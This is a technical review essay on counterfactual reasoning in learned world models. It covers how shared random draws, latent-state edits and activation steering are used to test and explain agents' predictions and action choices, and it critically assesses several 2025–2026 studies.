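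The word "counterfactual" often doesn't reliably indicate which kind of prediction a model makes. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses it for RSSM-style rollouts that run on freshly sampled codes and use no later observation. On Pearl's ladder, these rollouts are interventional predictions rather than counterfactual ones.

### Sharing the random draws

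In an imagined rollout, the hidden circumstances are the model's own random numbers, so they don't have to be inferred. Ma, Shi and Xu (2026), in *Twin Rollouts*, propose storing these numbers and reusing them at the same time steps in a second rollout with an edited state or different actions. In the wall-colour example, the enemy would then turn in both rollouts or in neither. In their illustration, a small grid world, the parts of the image that the intervention could not affect stayed almost the same when the random numbers were reused, but changed when new ones were drawn. They have not yet reported larger experiments.

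Shared draws also reduce the number of rollouts needed. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, a proposal for robot planning that does not yet report results, derive by how much. If the returns of two plans have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ under shared draws, the estimated difference from $M$ pairs of rollouts has variance

$$
\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{M},
$$

compared with $2\sigma^2/M$ for independent draws. With $\rho = 0.9$, a tenth as many rollouts give the same precision.

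But sharing draws does not settle what would have happened in a particular episode. Suppose an edit changes the enemy's move probabilities as follows.

| Enemy's move | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0 | 0.5 |

One way to sample a move is to draw a number $u$ between 0 and 1, add up the probabilities down the list of moves, and pick the move at which the total first exceeds $u$. With $u = 0.7$, before the edit the enemy stays, and after the edit it goes right. If we list the moves as left, right, stay, the same $u$ makes the enemy stay both times. The order of the list doesn't affect the probabilities, so we could not learn which order is correct from any amount of data.

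Another common method adds separate random noise, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each outcome's probability and picks the outcome with the largest total. With this method, if the enemy stayed before the edit, it stays afterwards with probability 2/3. The two methods are equivalent for generating a single rollout, but they can give different results for how an edit would have changed that rollout. Ma and colleagues treat them as equivalent.

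### Why recorded data cannot give the answer

*Counterfactual World Models* (November 2026) proves that this ambiguity affects any world model trained only on recorded transitions. Suppose the action taken gives the outcome $U$, a random number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and the alternative action would give either $U$ or $1-U$. Each action's outcomes have the same distribution in both cases, and recorded data never contain the outcomes of both actions for the same event, so the data can't show which case is true. But if the observed outcome was 0.9, the alternative would have given 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

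A model that infers the noise behind an outcome and reuses it has the same problem. Relabelling the noise separately for each action doesn't change any prediction about recorded data, but it does change which outcomes belong to the same event.

An answer therefore needs a further assumption, and the paper takes one from physics. Imagine a boat that chooses a heading while a hidden current pushes it. If the engine and the current act as separate forces, then over a short time a change of heading moves the boat by about the same amount whatever the current is doing. The corrected prediction is

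$$
\hat y' = y + \bigl(f(a') - f(a)\bigr),
$$

where $y$ is the embedding observed after the actual action $a$, $a'$ is the alternative action, and $f$ gives the world model's ordinary prediction for each. This requires no retraining.

Suppose the model predicted that the boat would end up 3 metres east on its actual heading and 1 metre east on the alternative, but it ended up 5 metres east. The current evidently carried it 2 metres further than expected, so the corrected prediction for the alternative is 5 + 1 − 3 = 3 metres, whereas an ordinary world model would still predict 1 metre.

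Now suppose there was no current, and the boat went further because its engine delivered 5/3 of the expected thrust. On the alternative heading it would have travelled 5/3 × 1, or about 1.7 metres. The correction still gives 3 metres, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected answer of 1 metre.

The correction is exact when the effect of changing the action doesn't depend on the disturbance. When the forces are smooth and separate, its squared error, as a fraction of the variance the disturbance causes, shrinks with the square of the step's duration, so halving a short step cuts that fraction to about a quarter. The paper proves that no method using only unpaired recorded data and the one observed outcome can guarantee a better rate. Collisions break the smoothness assumption because a small disturbance can determine whether a robot touches a block. The recorded actions must also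 cover the alternative action and not depend on anything hidden from the model. If a skipper steered against a current hidden from the model, its effect would be mixed with the rudder's in the model's predictions.

The experiments used rendered simulators and frozen image encoders from the DINOv2 and MAE families. On four tasks (a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a reaching arm and a container of liquid), the predictors explained 38–46% of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes without the correction and 86–96% with it. A reference predictor that was given the simulator's full state but not the disturbance explained only about 50%. The experimenters had set the disturbances to account for roughly half the variance, so the gain would be smaller where chance matters less.

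The highest scores came from applying the correction to physical quantities, such as joint angles, that a separate network read from the embeddings. Correcting the embeddings directly gave 73–94%. When a fault in the robot hand scaled the command, correcting the embeddings directly lowered the score to 6–11%, from 41–42% without correction.

After one attempt in a planning test, the model had to find the command that would have reached a goal under the same disturbance. It succeeded in 35–69% of events, while a planner with the true simulator but no knowledge of the outcome succeeded in 14–23%.

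All these tests changed an action over a single step. One could try the same formula on a latent edit, using the difference between predictions from the edited and the original state. The guarantee would hold only if the edit's effect were also independent of the disturbance. Dreamer's codes are discrete, so the correction there would have to apply to a quantity read from the state.

### Separating an action's effect from luck

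*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactuals to train agents. It defines a counterfactual world model as one that takes an observed transition as well as a state and an alternative action, and predicts what that action would have led to under the same environmental randomness.

The REINFORCE Look Back algorithm compares an action's return with the returns of alternatives under the same luck, and makes the action more likely if it did better. This comparison is less noisy than one with independent rollouts when luck affects returns more than the interaction between luck and actions does. For groups of four trajectories, a proof guarantees less noise if the standard deviation due to luck is at least 3.8 times that due to the interaction.

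They tested the algorithm on Chrome's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over or ducks under randomly placed obstacles. They trained a diffusion model, which generates frames from noise, and ran it backwards to infer the noise behind an observed frame. They then generated the frame again from that noise with a different action. Agents trained on these counterfactuals hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for agents trained on independent rollouts from an ordinary world model. The 7.9% figure varied much more across the fifteen training runs (±14.1 percentage points, compared with ±1.2 for the counterfactual agents), so a few failed runs may account for much of the gap.

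Kim and colleagues acknowledge that several causal models can fit the same environment. They prove that exact counterfactuals from any of these models give the right learning signal on average, so the choice of model matters little for training. This guarantee doesn't extend to an explanation of a single episode, because the models can disagree about that episode and there is nothing to average over.

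### Training latent states to respond to changes

A world model could also learn during training how changes should affect its latent state. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-JEPA, a model that represents a scene as a set of slots, roughly one per object. During training, the model sees only the earliest state of some objects in the recent past and has to infer their hidden states from the other objects.

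On CLEVRER, a set of questions about videos of interacting objects, hiding four of the seven slots raised accuracy on counterfactual questions from 47.7% to 68.8%. With a different encoder, hiding two slots worked best (60.2%, up from 41.1%), and hiding four reduced accuracy to 34.1%. On Push-T, a block-pushing task, a planner using C-JEPA succeeded 88.7% of the time. A model that used image patches reached 91.3%, but C-JEPA used only about 1% as many input features.

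Hiding an object changes the model's input but not the recorded video. If red blocks always happen to move with blue ones in the training data, C-JEPA can learn to predict one from the other even if neither affects the other. Nam and colleagues say they do not claim to identify causes. The CLEVRER scores also come from a separate question-answering network trained on C-JEPA's rollouts, so they don't directly test whether editing one slot has the right effect on the others.

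*Do-JEPA* instead intervenes, using pairs of simulator runs that share even the state of the random-number generator, so they differ only because of the action. In a synthetic system with one slot per variable, a model trained to locate the action's immediate effect found the right object in 99.95% of test cases. A model that only had to choose a single slot picked an irrelevant one every time.

On Push-T, paired training lowered the error in predicted physical effects by 13.5% when both training and testing used natural action sequences. In another pushing task with altered mass and friction, it lowered the error in predicted effects by about 20%. Paired training from scratch made ordinary predictions on this second task 51–53% less accurate, but fine-tuning an existing model avoided nearly all of that loss of accuracy.

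On the same slots, Do-JEPA also predicted the effects of actions better than C-JEPA-style masking, with 12% less error when the block moved. Do-JEPA's training is more relevant to latent edits, but it requires a simulator that can restore its exact state. It teaches the model about changed actions, so teaching it how the future should change when an enemy moves would require pairs in which the simulator moves the enemy.

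### Explaining a choice the agent has already made

Suppose the maze agent goes left because an enemy stands on the right, and the enemy then walks away. Applying Pearl's three steps to the maze shows that going right would have been safe. This helps us judge whether the agent was unlucky, but it doesn't explain why the agent went left, because the agent could not have known where the enemy would go.

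Yang and colleagues build this distinction into their design. One network, the filter, estimates the hidden circumstances from the history before the action, and the planner uses it to choose the next action. Another, the smoother, also uses the outcome and is for assessing actions afterwards. Like the filter, an explanation of a choice should use only the information the agent had before acting. For PlaNet, the relevant futures are the rollouts its planner compared before acting, even if those rollouts were wrong.

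The three steps are still useful if we apply them to the agent instead of the maze. The hidden circumstances are then the agent's random draws: its sampled code, its sampled action and, for PlaNet, the candidate plans. A researcher can record these draws, edit the enemy's position and rerun the decision with the same draws.

The answer may still depend on how the software turns random numbers into actions. If the edit lowers the probability of stepping left from 0.6 to 0.3, and the agent did step left, the chance that it would still have done so could be between 0 and 50%, depending on the sampling method. If the edit lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.02, that chance is at most about 2% under any method. A claim about what the agent would have done this time is therefore safe when the edit nearly reverses its preference. For smaller shifts, the researcher should report the probabilities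 before and after the edit.

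## Experiments that edit a world model and measure its predictions

Several researchers have edited the latent states of trained world models and measured the effects, but their standards of success differ widely. The easiest standard to meet is that a probe's reading changes. Harder ones require that the model's prediction changes, that it changes in the intended way, or that it remains as intended over many steps. Only the harder ones properly test the second claim about the maze agent, that editing the enemy's position changes what the world model predicts.

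### When the same probe makes the edit and scores it

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) edited VideoMAE, a 12-layer network that learned from videos by filling in hidden patches. The test videos came from IntPhys, a benchmark that pairs physically possible scenes with impossible ones, such as an object that disappears behind a screen and reappears somewhere else. Alam trained a linear probe at each layer to tell possible scenes from impossible ones. The best probe, at layer 5, was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

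Alam then added multiples of that probe's weight vector to the layer's activations for 72 videos. A shift of +5 raised the probability of "impossible" to 1.0 and a shift of −5 lowered it to about 0, so each shift put all the videos in a single class.

This looks like complete control, but the probability is the output of the probe that supplied the direction. If the probe computes a score $w \cdot f + b$ from the average activation $f$, then after a shift of size $\alpha$ the score is

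$$
w \cdot \Bigl(f + \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}\Bigr) + b = (w \cdot f + b) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert .
$$

The score has to rise, whatever the probe learned. A probe trained on random labels would give the same result.

The evidence about location has a similar problem. Shifts at layers 0 to 5 changed the classification, but shifts at layers 6 to 11 could not, because the probe reads layer 5. Alam nevertheless concludes from this difference that the network represents physical plausibility in the earlier layers. Alam also takes the 90.0° angle between the physics direction and a direction for left–right motion to mean that the network encodes the two separately, but two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are usually within a few degrees of 90°.

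A shift made at an early layer still moves the probe's reading several layers later. Alam doesn't report a comparison with a shift along a random direction and didn't generate video from the edited states, so we can't tell whether the shift changed VideoMAE's predictions about physics.

### Whether the prediction changes at all

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, measured predictions directly in two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, for the Atari games Breakout and Pong. DIAMOND generates frames by gradually removing noise. Zhang first trained probes on 10,000 frames per game, taking the true positions from the game's memory. The table gives the best linear $R^2$ for Breakout, where 1 is perfect, 0 equals always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

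| Probe input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |

A linear probe could read the paddle's position from the pixels but not the ball's, so the models must have made the ball's position readable. In IRIS, the encoder that turns each frame into tokens did most of this. A probe on its output scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and a probe on the transformer scored only 0.02 higher.

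Zhang then shifted the activations in layer 5 of the IRIS transformer on Breakout by $\alpha \hat w$, where $\hat w$ is a probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token predictions before and after the shift. The divergence rose with the size of the shift, and the correlation was about 0.97 for each coordinate of the ball and for the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions.

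That correlation is much weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any direction would produce it. The divergence is zero when there is no shift, and for small shifts it grows with the square of $\alpha$:

$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha^2\, \hat w^\top F\, \hat w ,
$$

where $F$ describes how sensitive the prediction is to the activations. If a researcher tries evenly spaced shifts starting from zero, the correlation between $|\alpha|$ and $\alpha^2$ is about 0.97. A random direction would therefore score about as well unless the prediction ignored it completely. Zhang compared the probes with raw pixels, an untrained model and shuffled labels, but reports no random direction for the shifts.

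The size of the effect is more informative. At $\alpha = 40$ the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball, a ratio of about 16. Zhang suggests that IRIS relies more on the paddle's position. That may be true, but equal shifts in the activations may not represent equal movements on the screen, because a shift of $\alpha$ changes a probe's reading by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$ and $\lVert w \rVert$ can differ a lot between probes. A fairer comparison would move the ball and the paddle by the same number of pixels.

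Both effects are also small compared with that of another of Zhang's edits. Overwriting the token for the part of the screen that holds the score and some of the bricks produced a divergence above 1 and changed about half of the predicted tokens.

The divergence also doesn't show what changed. A shift meant to move the ball to the right might blur it, move the paddle or remove a brick, and each would count as an effect. IRIS has a decoder, so a researcher could turn the predicted tokens into a frame and look for the ball. Zhang calls a shift along a single direction "a coarse intervention" and suggests more targeted methods.

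### Whether the model follows the intended future

The two-disc experiment in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* checks whether an edit has the intended effect. Yang Liu and Yuming Chen edited the latent state once to change a disc's velocity, let the model predict 12 more steps without observations or further edits, and compared the result with a simulator that had made the same change. Their recurrent model receives noisy positions and velocities as numbers, so it doesn't have to interpret images. Its training also included such changes, since in half of the data the simulator altered one component of one disc's velocity partway through.

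Liu and Chen used 1,024 pairs of original and altered runs to learn the patch's directions and the map that sets how far to move along each. They tried between 1 and 32 directions. One or two were too few, and four was the smallest number that worked.

A test case counted as a success only if it met limits on five errors:

- the error in the edited velocity immediately after the patch
- the error in 13 derived quantities, such as the distance between the discs
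- the average error over the next 12 steps
- the largest error in any position or velocity that the edit should have left alone
- violations of the simulator's physics, such as overlapping discs.

Liu and Chen finalized the method on three trained models, then trained three new ones to test it without further changes. They had decided in advance that two of the three new models had to pass. To pass, a model needed a success rate of at least 80% both in futures without a collision and in futures with one. The respective rates were 87% and 91% for the first model, 100% and 92% for the second, and 71% and 97% for the third, which therefore failed. A random patch of the same size passed in none of the models. The controls that aimed the patch at the wrong disc or applied it at the wrong time also gave the required results.

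This is a much better test than a correlation with shift size, but the limits are fairly loose for small edits. The paper lists the normalisation scales, so we can calculate the errors of a model that ignored the request but was otherwise perfect. In futures without a collision, these errors would be as follows, with the ranges covering the different discs and axes.

| Requested change in velocity | Error in edited velocity | Average error over 12 steps |
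|---|---|---|
| 0.066 | 0.16–0.18 | 0.09–0.10 |
| 0.132 | 0.33–0.37 | 0.17–0.20 |
| 0.264 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.34–0.40 |
| Limit for success | 0.39 | 0.29 |

A model that ignored every requested change would fail these two limits only when the change was the largest of the three sizes. If the sizes were equally common, it would pass about two thirds of the time, which is below the required 80% but not far below the third model's 71%. The random patch doesn't show whether a model is ignoring requests, because the patch can fail simply by disrupting the state. Success rates for the largest changes alone would be more convincing than pooled rates.

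Liu and Chen also tried to edit positions, shifting one coordinate of one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 and leaving the velocities alone. The rollouts passed in all three models at every size, but they also passed with a random patch and with no patch, probably because of the same looseness. Without a collision, a model that ignored even the largest shift would have an average error of at most 0.13, well within the limit for velocity edits. The test that aims the patch at the wrong disc also failed. Liu and Chen conclude that they have no evidence for a specific position edit, though the state may still contain position information and such an edit may still be possible.

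The velocity patch did generalise in two ways. The directions and map fitted at step 7 also worked at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, again in two of the three new models at each step. The map could also change both components of a disc's velocity at once, with a typical success rate of 90%, although Liu and Chen had fitted it only to changes in one component.

Four directions are enough to start the new future, but Liu and Chen do not claim that they represent four physical quantities or that the model's state is four-dimensional. The follow-up, *Compact but Moving*, shows why such a claim would be wrong. After one step, only 0.8–13.7% of the patch's effect (measured by squared length) was still in the original four directions. When the experimenters carried those directions forward using a linear approximation of the model's update, the moved directions captured 87–97% of the effect. A researcher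 who tried to sustain the edit by holding the original directions fixed would therefore be controlling mostly the wrong part of the state after one step.

### Readable quantities that resist editing

The disc's velocity and position are both easy to decode, but only the velocity edit passed. orikabeli found a sharper contrast in the small JEPA model with the arm and the T-shaped block. That model has 15 million parameters and comes from *LeWorldModel* (2026), which describes a way to train a JEPA stably from raw pixels.

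The blog post measures selectivity, which is how much an edit changes its target compared with everything else. The separately trained networks that read the edited encoding had an $R^2$ of at least 0.984 on held-out frames. All the edits used the same ten test frames. Adding a probe direction moved the arm by 60 to 340 pixels while the scene stayed coherent, and patching from a donor frame also moved it selectively when the block's angle matched in both frames. Edits using differences of means reached a selectivity of only about 2. Clamping sparse autoencoder features failed, even with larger autoencoders and several features at once.

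No method moved the block sideways without shifting the arm by nearly as much. A linear probe could read the block's horizontal coordinate with an $R^2$ of 0.73 after the first of the encoder's 12 layers, but edits had little selective effect on anything until about layer 10.

orikabeli blames the training data. The arm often moves by itself, but the block moves only when the arm pushes it, so the encoder never had to learn to represent a moving block separately from a moving arm. The post concludes that no edit to the finished model could separate them.

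The explanation fits the asymmetry between arm and block, but it is untested. The obvious test is to retrain the encoder on frames with the arm and block placed independently, which the post lists as a next step, along with trying C-JEPA's object masking. There are also reasons to doubt the explanation. This encoder processes one frame at a time, so the explanation should depend on which combinations of positions occur, and the post doesn't report how strongly the positions are correlated. The separate readers could also distinguish the arm's position from the block's very accurately, so the encoding does separate them in some form. *Do-JEPA* trained models of the same type on paired simulator runs, but it measured their predictions about changed actions and did not edit their latent states.

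Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, provide the controlled comparison that the blog post lacks, though in different environments. They trained the same 25-million-parameter transformer on several versions of the board game Othello and on Rayworld, in which an observer sees two moving discs as a one-dimensional strip of pixels. They then edited the model's state, for example to change the colour of one token on the board, and compared its next prediction with the simulator's output after the same edit. Their score is

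$$
\text{edit index} = \frac{d_{\text{unedited}} - d_{\text{edited}}}{d_{\text{unedited}} + d_{\text{edited}}} ,
$$

where each $d$ is the distance from the model's prediction to the simulator's output without or with the edit. It counts only the parts of the output that should change, and runs from −1 (nothing happened) to +1 (a perfect edit).

One of their methods makes the smallest change that causes a linear probe to give the desired reading. Another, the inverse map, is a network trained to produce a latent state from the simulator's state. Its output replaces the model's activations at one layer. The probe score in the table is 1 for perfect decoding and 0 for a guess that doesn't use the model.

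| Environment | Probe score | Edit index, linear probe | Edit index, inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Simpler placement, tokens flip | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Simpler placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld | 0.872 | −0.10 | +0.59 |

The fourth row is the extreme case of orikabeli's explanation. Without flips, standard placement makes every game fill the same checkerboard pattern, so a token's cell determines its colour. A probe can then read the colour perfectly, even from an untrained network, but the training data contain no examples of what would follow if a token had the other colour, and every edit fails. The impossibility of the edited boards does not seem to be enough to explain these failures, because linear-probe edits in standard Othello worked just as well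 for boards that no legal game could reach (+0.84) as for boards that one could (+0.79).

So training data can make a readable quantity uneditable. The correlation between arm and block is much weaker than this, though, and edits can fail without any such correlation, as in Rayworld, where two discs move independently except that they never collide. After the linear edit, the probe read exactly the new position, but the disc in the predicted frame stayed at the old one. Alam's measure would have counted this edit as a complete success.

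The inverse map moved the disc, so a suitable latent state existed that the probe's directions had failed to reach. The same could be true of orikabeli's block, since the blog post did not try an inverse map. However, the map's success in Rayworld does not show that the model ever represents a disc's position. Brodjian and colleagues found that the transformer has already formed a rough version of the next frame by the middle layers, and that the map controls the prediction by writing in a new one.

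Changing the training also made the state easier to edit. When the model had to draw each next frame from a viewpoint supplied only after its latent state was fixed, the edit index for the linear probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55 in a version with eight pixels. The gain disappeared when the drawing step had access to earlier frames. A model is apparently more likely to store a quantity in an editable form when it needs that quantity for many different predictions. All these scores are for a single predicted step and a single architecture.

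None of these experiments shows an agent changing its choice. VideoMAE and the transformers that Brodjian and colleagues trained have no agent, and Liu and Chen set every action to zero. IRIS has a policy, but a shift inside the transformer cannot affect it during play. orikabeli edited only the encoder and never ran the predictor on the result. This last experiment looks the easiest to extend to an agent's choices, because planners for JEPA models choose actions by comparing predicted embeddings with a goal. One could move the arm in the encoding, run the planner, and see whether it chooses the push that suits the arm's new position.

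## Experiments on world-model agents that measure the choice of action

Several studies intervene on an agent that has a world model and measure how it behaves. Some change the agent's weights, which turns it into a different agent. Others replace its plan, scramble its predictions of the future, or push its activations towards those of more successful runs. Few change one specific thing in one latent state, such as the position of an enemy. There seems to be no published experiment that removes an object from the latent state of an RSSM, or changes a reward the RSSM predicts, and checks whether the agent's action changes in the way an explanation implies.

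### Edits to Dreamer's weights

*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025) searched for circuits, small subsets of the network's weights that store memories and use them to act. The search is differentiable, so gradient descent can select which weights to keep, and a binary mask switches off the rest. The smallest circuits retained full task performance with 0.16% of the original parameters.

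This shows that a few weights are enough for the behaviour, but the full agent may not have relied on them. Sobotka also found that such masks improved undertrained agents, so searching for a mask is partly a way of training the network. A useful further test would be to remove the circuit, leave the other 99.84% of the weights unchanged, and see whether the behaviour disappears.

Sobotka then used the circuits to guide gradient-based edits of the model, with an average success rate of 90% at changing the agent's behaviour.

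The masks and the model edits both act on weights. Suppose a weight edit makes the maze agent step towards enemies. Its latent state may represent the enemy exactly as before, while the actor follows a new rule in that episode and every later one. A latent edit keeps the old rule and changes the actor's input at one moment. The 90% figure is good evidence that we can control the modified agent, but it doesn't show what the original agent would have done if its latent state had represented a different situation.

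### A latent state that the actor fails to use

In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained DreamerV3 on four grid-world tasks in sequence. A buffer kept all earlier experience, so the world model continued to train on old tasks while the agent learned new ones. After the full sequence, the agent did poorly on the second task, which requires finding a gap in a wall, scoring between 0.25 and 0.51 out of 1 across the three training runs. It scored at least 0.79 on the other tasks.

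Nijjer checked each component separately. For the forgotten task, the reward head still separated successful steps from unrewarded ones, with a gap 99–106% as large as when the agent had just learned the task. It also worked on episodes played by the degraded agent and predicted no reward in the failed ones. The critic's values stayed high, and the continuation head still detected the ends of episodes.

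Nijjer then froze the whole world model and retrained only the actor on imagined rollouts, without any new experience of the environment. Dreamer's usual reinforcement learning failed to restore the skill in all three runs. The other method scored each rollout with the frozen reward and value heads and trained the actor to copy the best quarter. This succeeded in all three, raising the scores from 0.38, 0.66 and 0.66 to 0.85, 0.92 and 0.85. (Two of the three actors had evidently lost only part of the skill.)

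So the latent state supported accurate reward predictions, and a retrained actor could solve the task from it, but the original actor still chose badly. Someone who probed this agent might have explained a step by saying that the agent predicted a reward in that direction. That explanation could have been false even though the agent did predict the reward.

It is less clear that the actor itself changed, because the latent space had also drifted, giving old situations somewhat different codes. In a separate test without the buffer, Nijjer froze the actor's weights after the first task and let the world model keep learning, and the agent's score on that task fell to 0, 0 and 0.07. An actor can therefore lose a skill because its own rule changes or because the codes it reads change. Either way, the failure lies between the latent state and the action, where probes of the reward head can't detect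 it. The drift also means that an edit fitted to one checkpoint might not work on a later one.

Nijjer's rollouts can mislead anyone who uses them to explain an agent's choices. In a task with lava, 99.7% of imagined rollouts ended before the 15-step horizon, but the model kept generating states after the ending, and the first scoring method counted them. As a result, 10–38% of the rollouts that the actor learned to copy showed the agent walking into the lava. A researcher who edits a predicted outcome should ignore everything after the predicted end of the episode.

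### Wrong predictions and wrong objectives

A decision-time planner uses its predictions to choose actions, so a bad choice can come from the predictions or from the objective that scores them. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) show how to tell the two apart. They propose a new way to train JEPA world models, but the decisions they examined come from LeWorldModel, the model they wanted to improve. LeWorldModel controls a simulated robot arm that has to move a cube to a position shown in a picture.

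They took decisions from failed attempts and restored the simulator to the moment of planning. From that moment they ran the original plan, and then an alternative that the planner had considered during its search. Each plan $A$ has two costs:

$$
J_{\text{pred}}(A) = \lVert \hat z_{t+25}(A) - z_g \rVert^2, \qquad J_{\text{obs}}(A) = \lVert z_{t+25}(A) - z_g \rVert^2 .
$$

Here $\hat z_{t+25}(A)$ is the embedding that the model predicts 25 steps ahead, $z_{t+25}(A)$ is the embedding of what actually happened, and $z_g$ is the embedding of the goal. The planner looks for a low predicted cost. The costs in one decision were as follows.

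| Plan | Predicted cost | Cost of the actual outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.87 | 227.16 | failed |
| Alternative | 55.00 | 81.32 | succeeded |

The objective ranks the two actual outcomes correctly, so the error is in the predictions. If they had been accurate, the alternative would have ranked higher.

In another decision, the original plan left the cube 10.00 cm from the goal and the alternative brought it within 1.49 cm. Yet the objective assigned a lower cost to the actual outcome of the original plan (207.37) than to that of the alternative (345.24). Distance between embeddings was a poor measure of distance from the goal, so a perfect predictor would not have helped. Explaining both failures by saying that the agent expected its plan to work would hide this difference, and we might try to fix the second by improving the predictor.

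The arm failed on a third decision after Zeng and colleagues changed only the colours or brightness of the images. It succeeded when they restored the original appearance for the first planning call and left the rest of the procedure unchanged.

Wrong objectives may be common in this model. Zeng and colleagues compared states physically near a reference state with states far from it, and in 45.5% of comparisons the encoder placed the far state at least as close to the reference as the near one. Random guessing would give 50%. However, the states were sampled, and the planner may never have to choose between states like these.

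Zeng and colleagues caution that the replays locate inconsistencies "without isolating a unique internal cause". Replaying alternative plans changed the actions that the arm executed, but not the network. The planner combines its best candidates, as PlaNet's does, so a better score for one alternative does not show that the planner would have chosen it.

A stronger test would have the planner search using costs computed from actual outcomes instead of predicted ones. A researcher could get these by running every candidate in the simulator and encoding the outcome. The planner considers 300 candidates in each of ten rounds, so this would take 3,000 runs. If the resulting plan succeeded, we could be more confident that wrong predictions had caused the failure.

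### Changing the future that a robot policy generates

World action models are robot policies that generate both actions and a short prediction of future video, usually in latent form. In some designs, the part of the network that produces actions can read the predicted future. A researcher can then change the prediction and measure the resulting action. This is close to the experiment needed to test an explanation such as "it reached left because it predicted the cup there."

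Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with two such policies in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*. They left the representation of the current frame alone and changed the two predicted future frames, either by mixing each frame with noise, up to a strength of 0.50, or by swapping the order of the frames while the model was generating them. The table shows the effects of the strongest versions of these edits.

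| Edit to the predicted future | Tasks | Change in actions | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | familiar and altered | under 1% | no substantial fall |
| Swapped order | familiar | 2.3–2.4% | 6–11% |
| Swapped order | altered scenes | 12.8–14.4% | 24–32% |

The policies' weights stayed the same, so the predicted future does influence the action in these models. It influenced the action even on familiar tasks, where policies that had access to the predicted future performed 2–4% worse than matched policies that did not. A prediction can therefore be part of the correct explanation of an action without making the action better.

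Tang and colleagues conclude that the policies depend mainly on the order of predicted events and are little affected by errors in their content. I doubt that the edits separate order from content cleanly. At a strength of 0.50, much of the original content may still be readable through the noise. Swapping the frames also changes content, since it puts a later scene where the earlier one should be. A better test of content would replace a predicted grasp on the left with an equally clear predicted grasp on the right, then check whether the arm goes right.

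*From Imagined Futures to Executable Actions* (2026) studies a robot policy that infers its actions from the difference between the current frame and an imagined one. Replacing the imagined frame with a copy of the current frame, or a noisy copy, reduced performance. The replacement removes all information about the future at once, so the result can't show which predicted event mattered.

The effect of an edit may also depend on when in a task it is made. In *Learning to Use Imagination*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) disturbed predictions at different distances into the future while a real robot performed five long tasks. Searching and approaching were more sensitive to the middle and distant predictions, while grasping, placing and handing over were more sensitive to the near ones. Editing a distant prediction during a grasp could therefore wrongly suggest that the robot does not use its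 predictions, even though the same edit a few seconds earlier would have changed its path.

### Steering world action models

In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) edited activations, without changing the weights, to make three world action models more robust to a moved camera, a different starting gripper position, or noisy images.

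They began by predicting which models they could steer. For each disturbance, they recorded activations from contrasting runs, such as those with clean and noisy images. They reduced the activations to the three dimensions that best captured the differences, because with thousands of dimensions and few examples, a plane can separate almost any two groups. They then fitted a separating plane and measured its average error with the hinge loss, which is 0 for perfect separation and 1 for guessing. They expected steering to work only on Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, because the groups separated well in those models but poorly in LingBot-VA.

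The simpler of their two methods adds the average difference between the groups, as in earlier work on language models. The other, WA-LQR, adjusts the edit to the current activation. If $z$ is the activation reduced to 64 dimensions, $v$ is the direction of the average difference with length 1, and $\beta^*$ is the desired position along it, the edit is

$$
u = K\,(\beta^* - v^\top z)\,v ,
$$

which shrinks to zero as the activation approaches the target. The matrix $K$ comes from a linear quadratic regulator, a standard method in control theory that balances the remaining error against the size of the edits. It needs a linear approximation of how each layer passes on small changes, and this approximation turned out to be accurate. The average success rates were:

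| Model | Disturbance | No steering | Added difference | WA-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Policy | camera | 46.0% | 49.3% | 59.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy | gripper | 61.3% | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Cosmos-Policy | noise | 26.7% | 67.3% | 58.7% |
| DiT4DiT | gripper | 65.7% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| DiT4DiT | noise | 15.6% | 43.3% | 48.9% |
| LingBot-VA | camera | 48.0% | 41.0% | 51.0% |
| LingBot-VA | gripper | 72.0% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
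| LingBot-VA | noise | 59.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |

The prediction was broadly right, with large gains under noise for both models that Hong and colleagues expected to be steerable. Each average has a standard error of about 4 to 5 points, so LingBot-VA's small gains and DiT4DiT's gain with the gripper could be due to chance. Steering did not help LingBot-VA, but it did affect it, since adding the difference under noise cut its success by 21 points.

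Three models are not many to base a general rule on, and part of the pattern has another possible explanation. Noise harmed LingBot-VA much less to begin with, so it had less to gain. If noise barely disturbs a model, it may also barely separate the model's activations. This doesn't explain the camera results, where LingBot-VA and Cosmos-Policy started at the same level.

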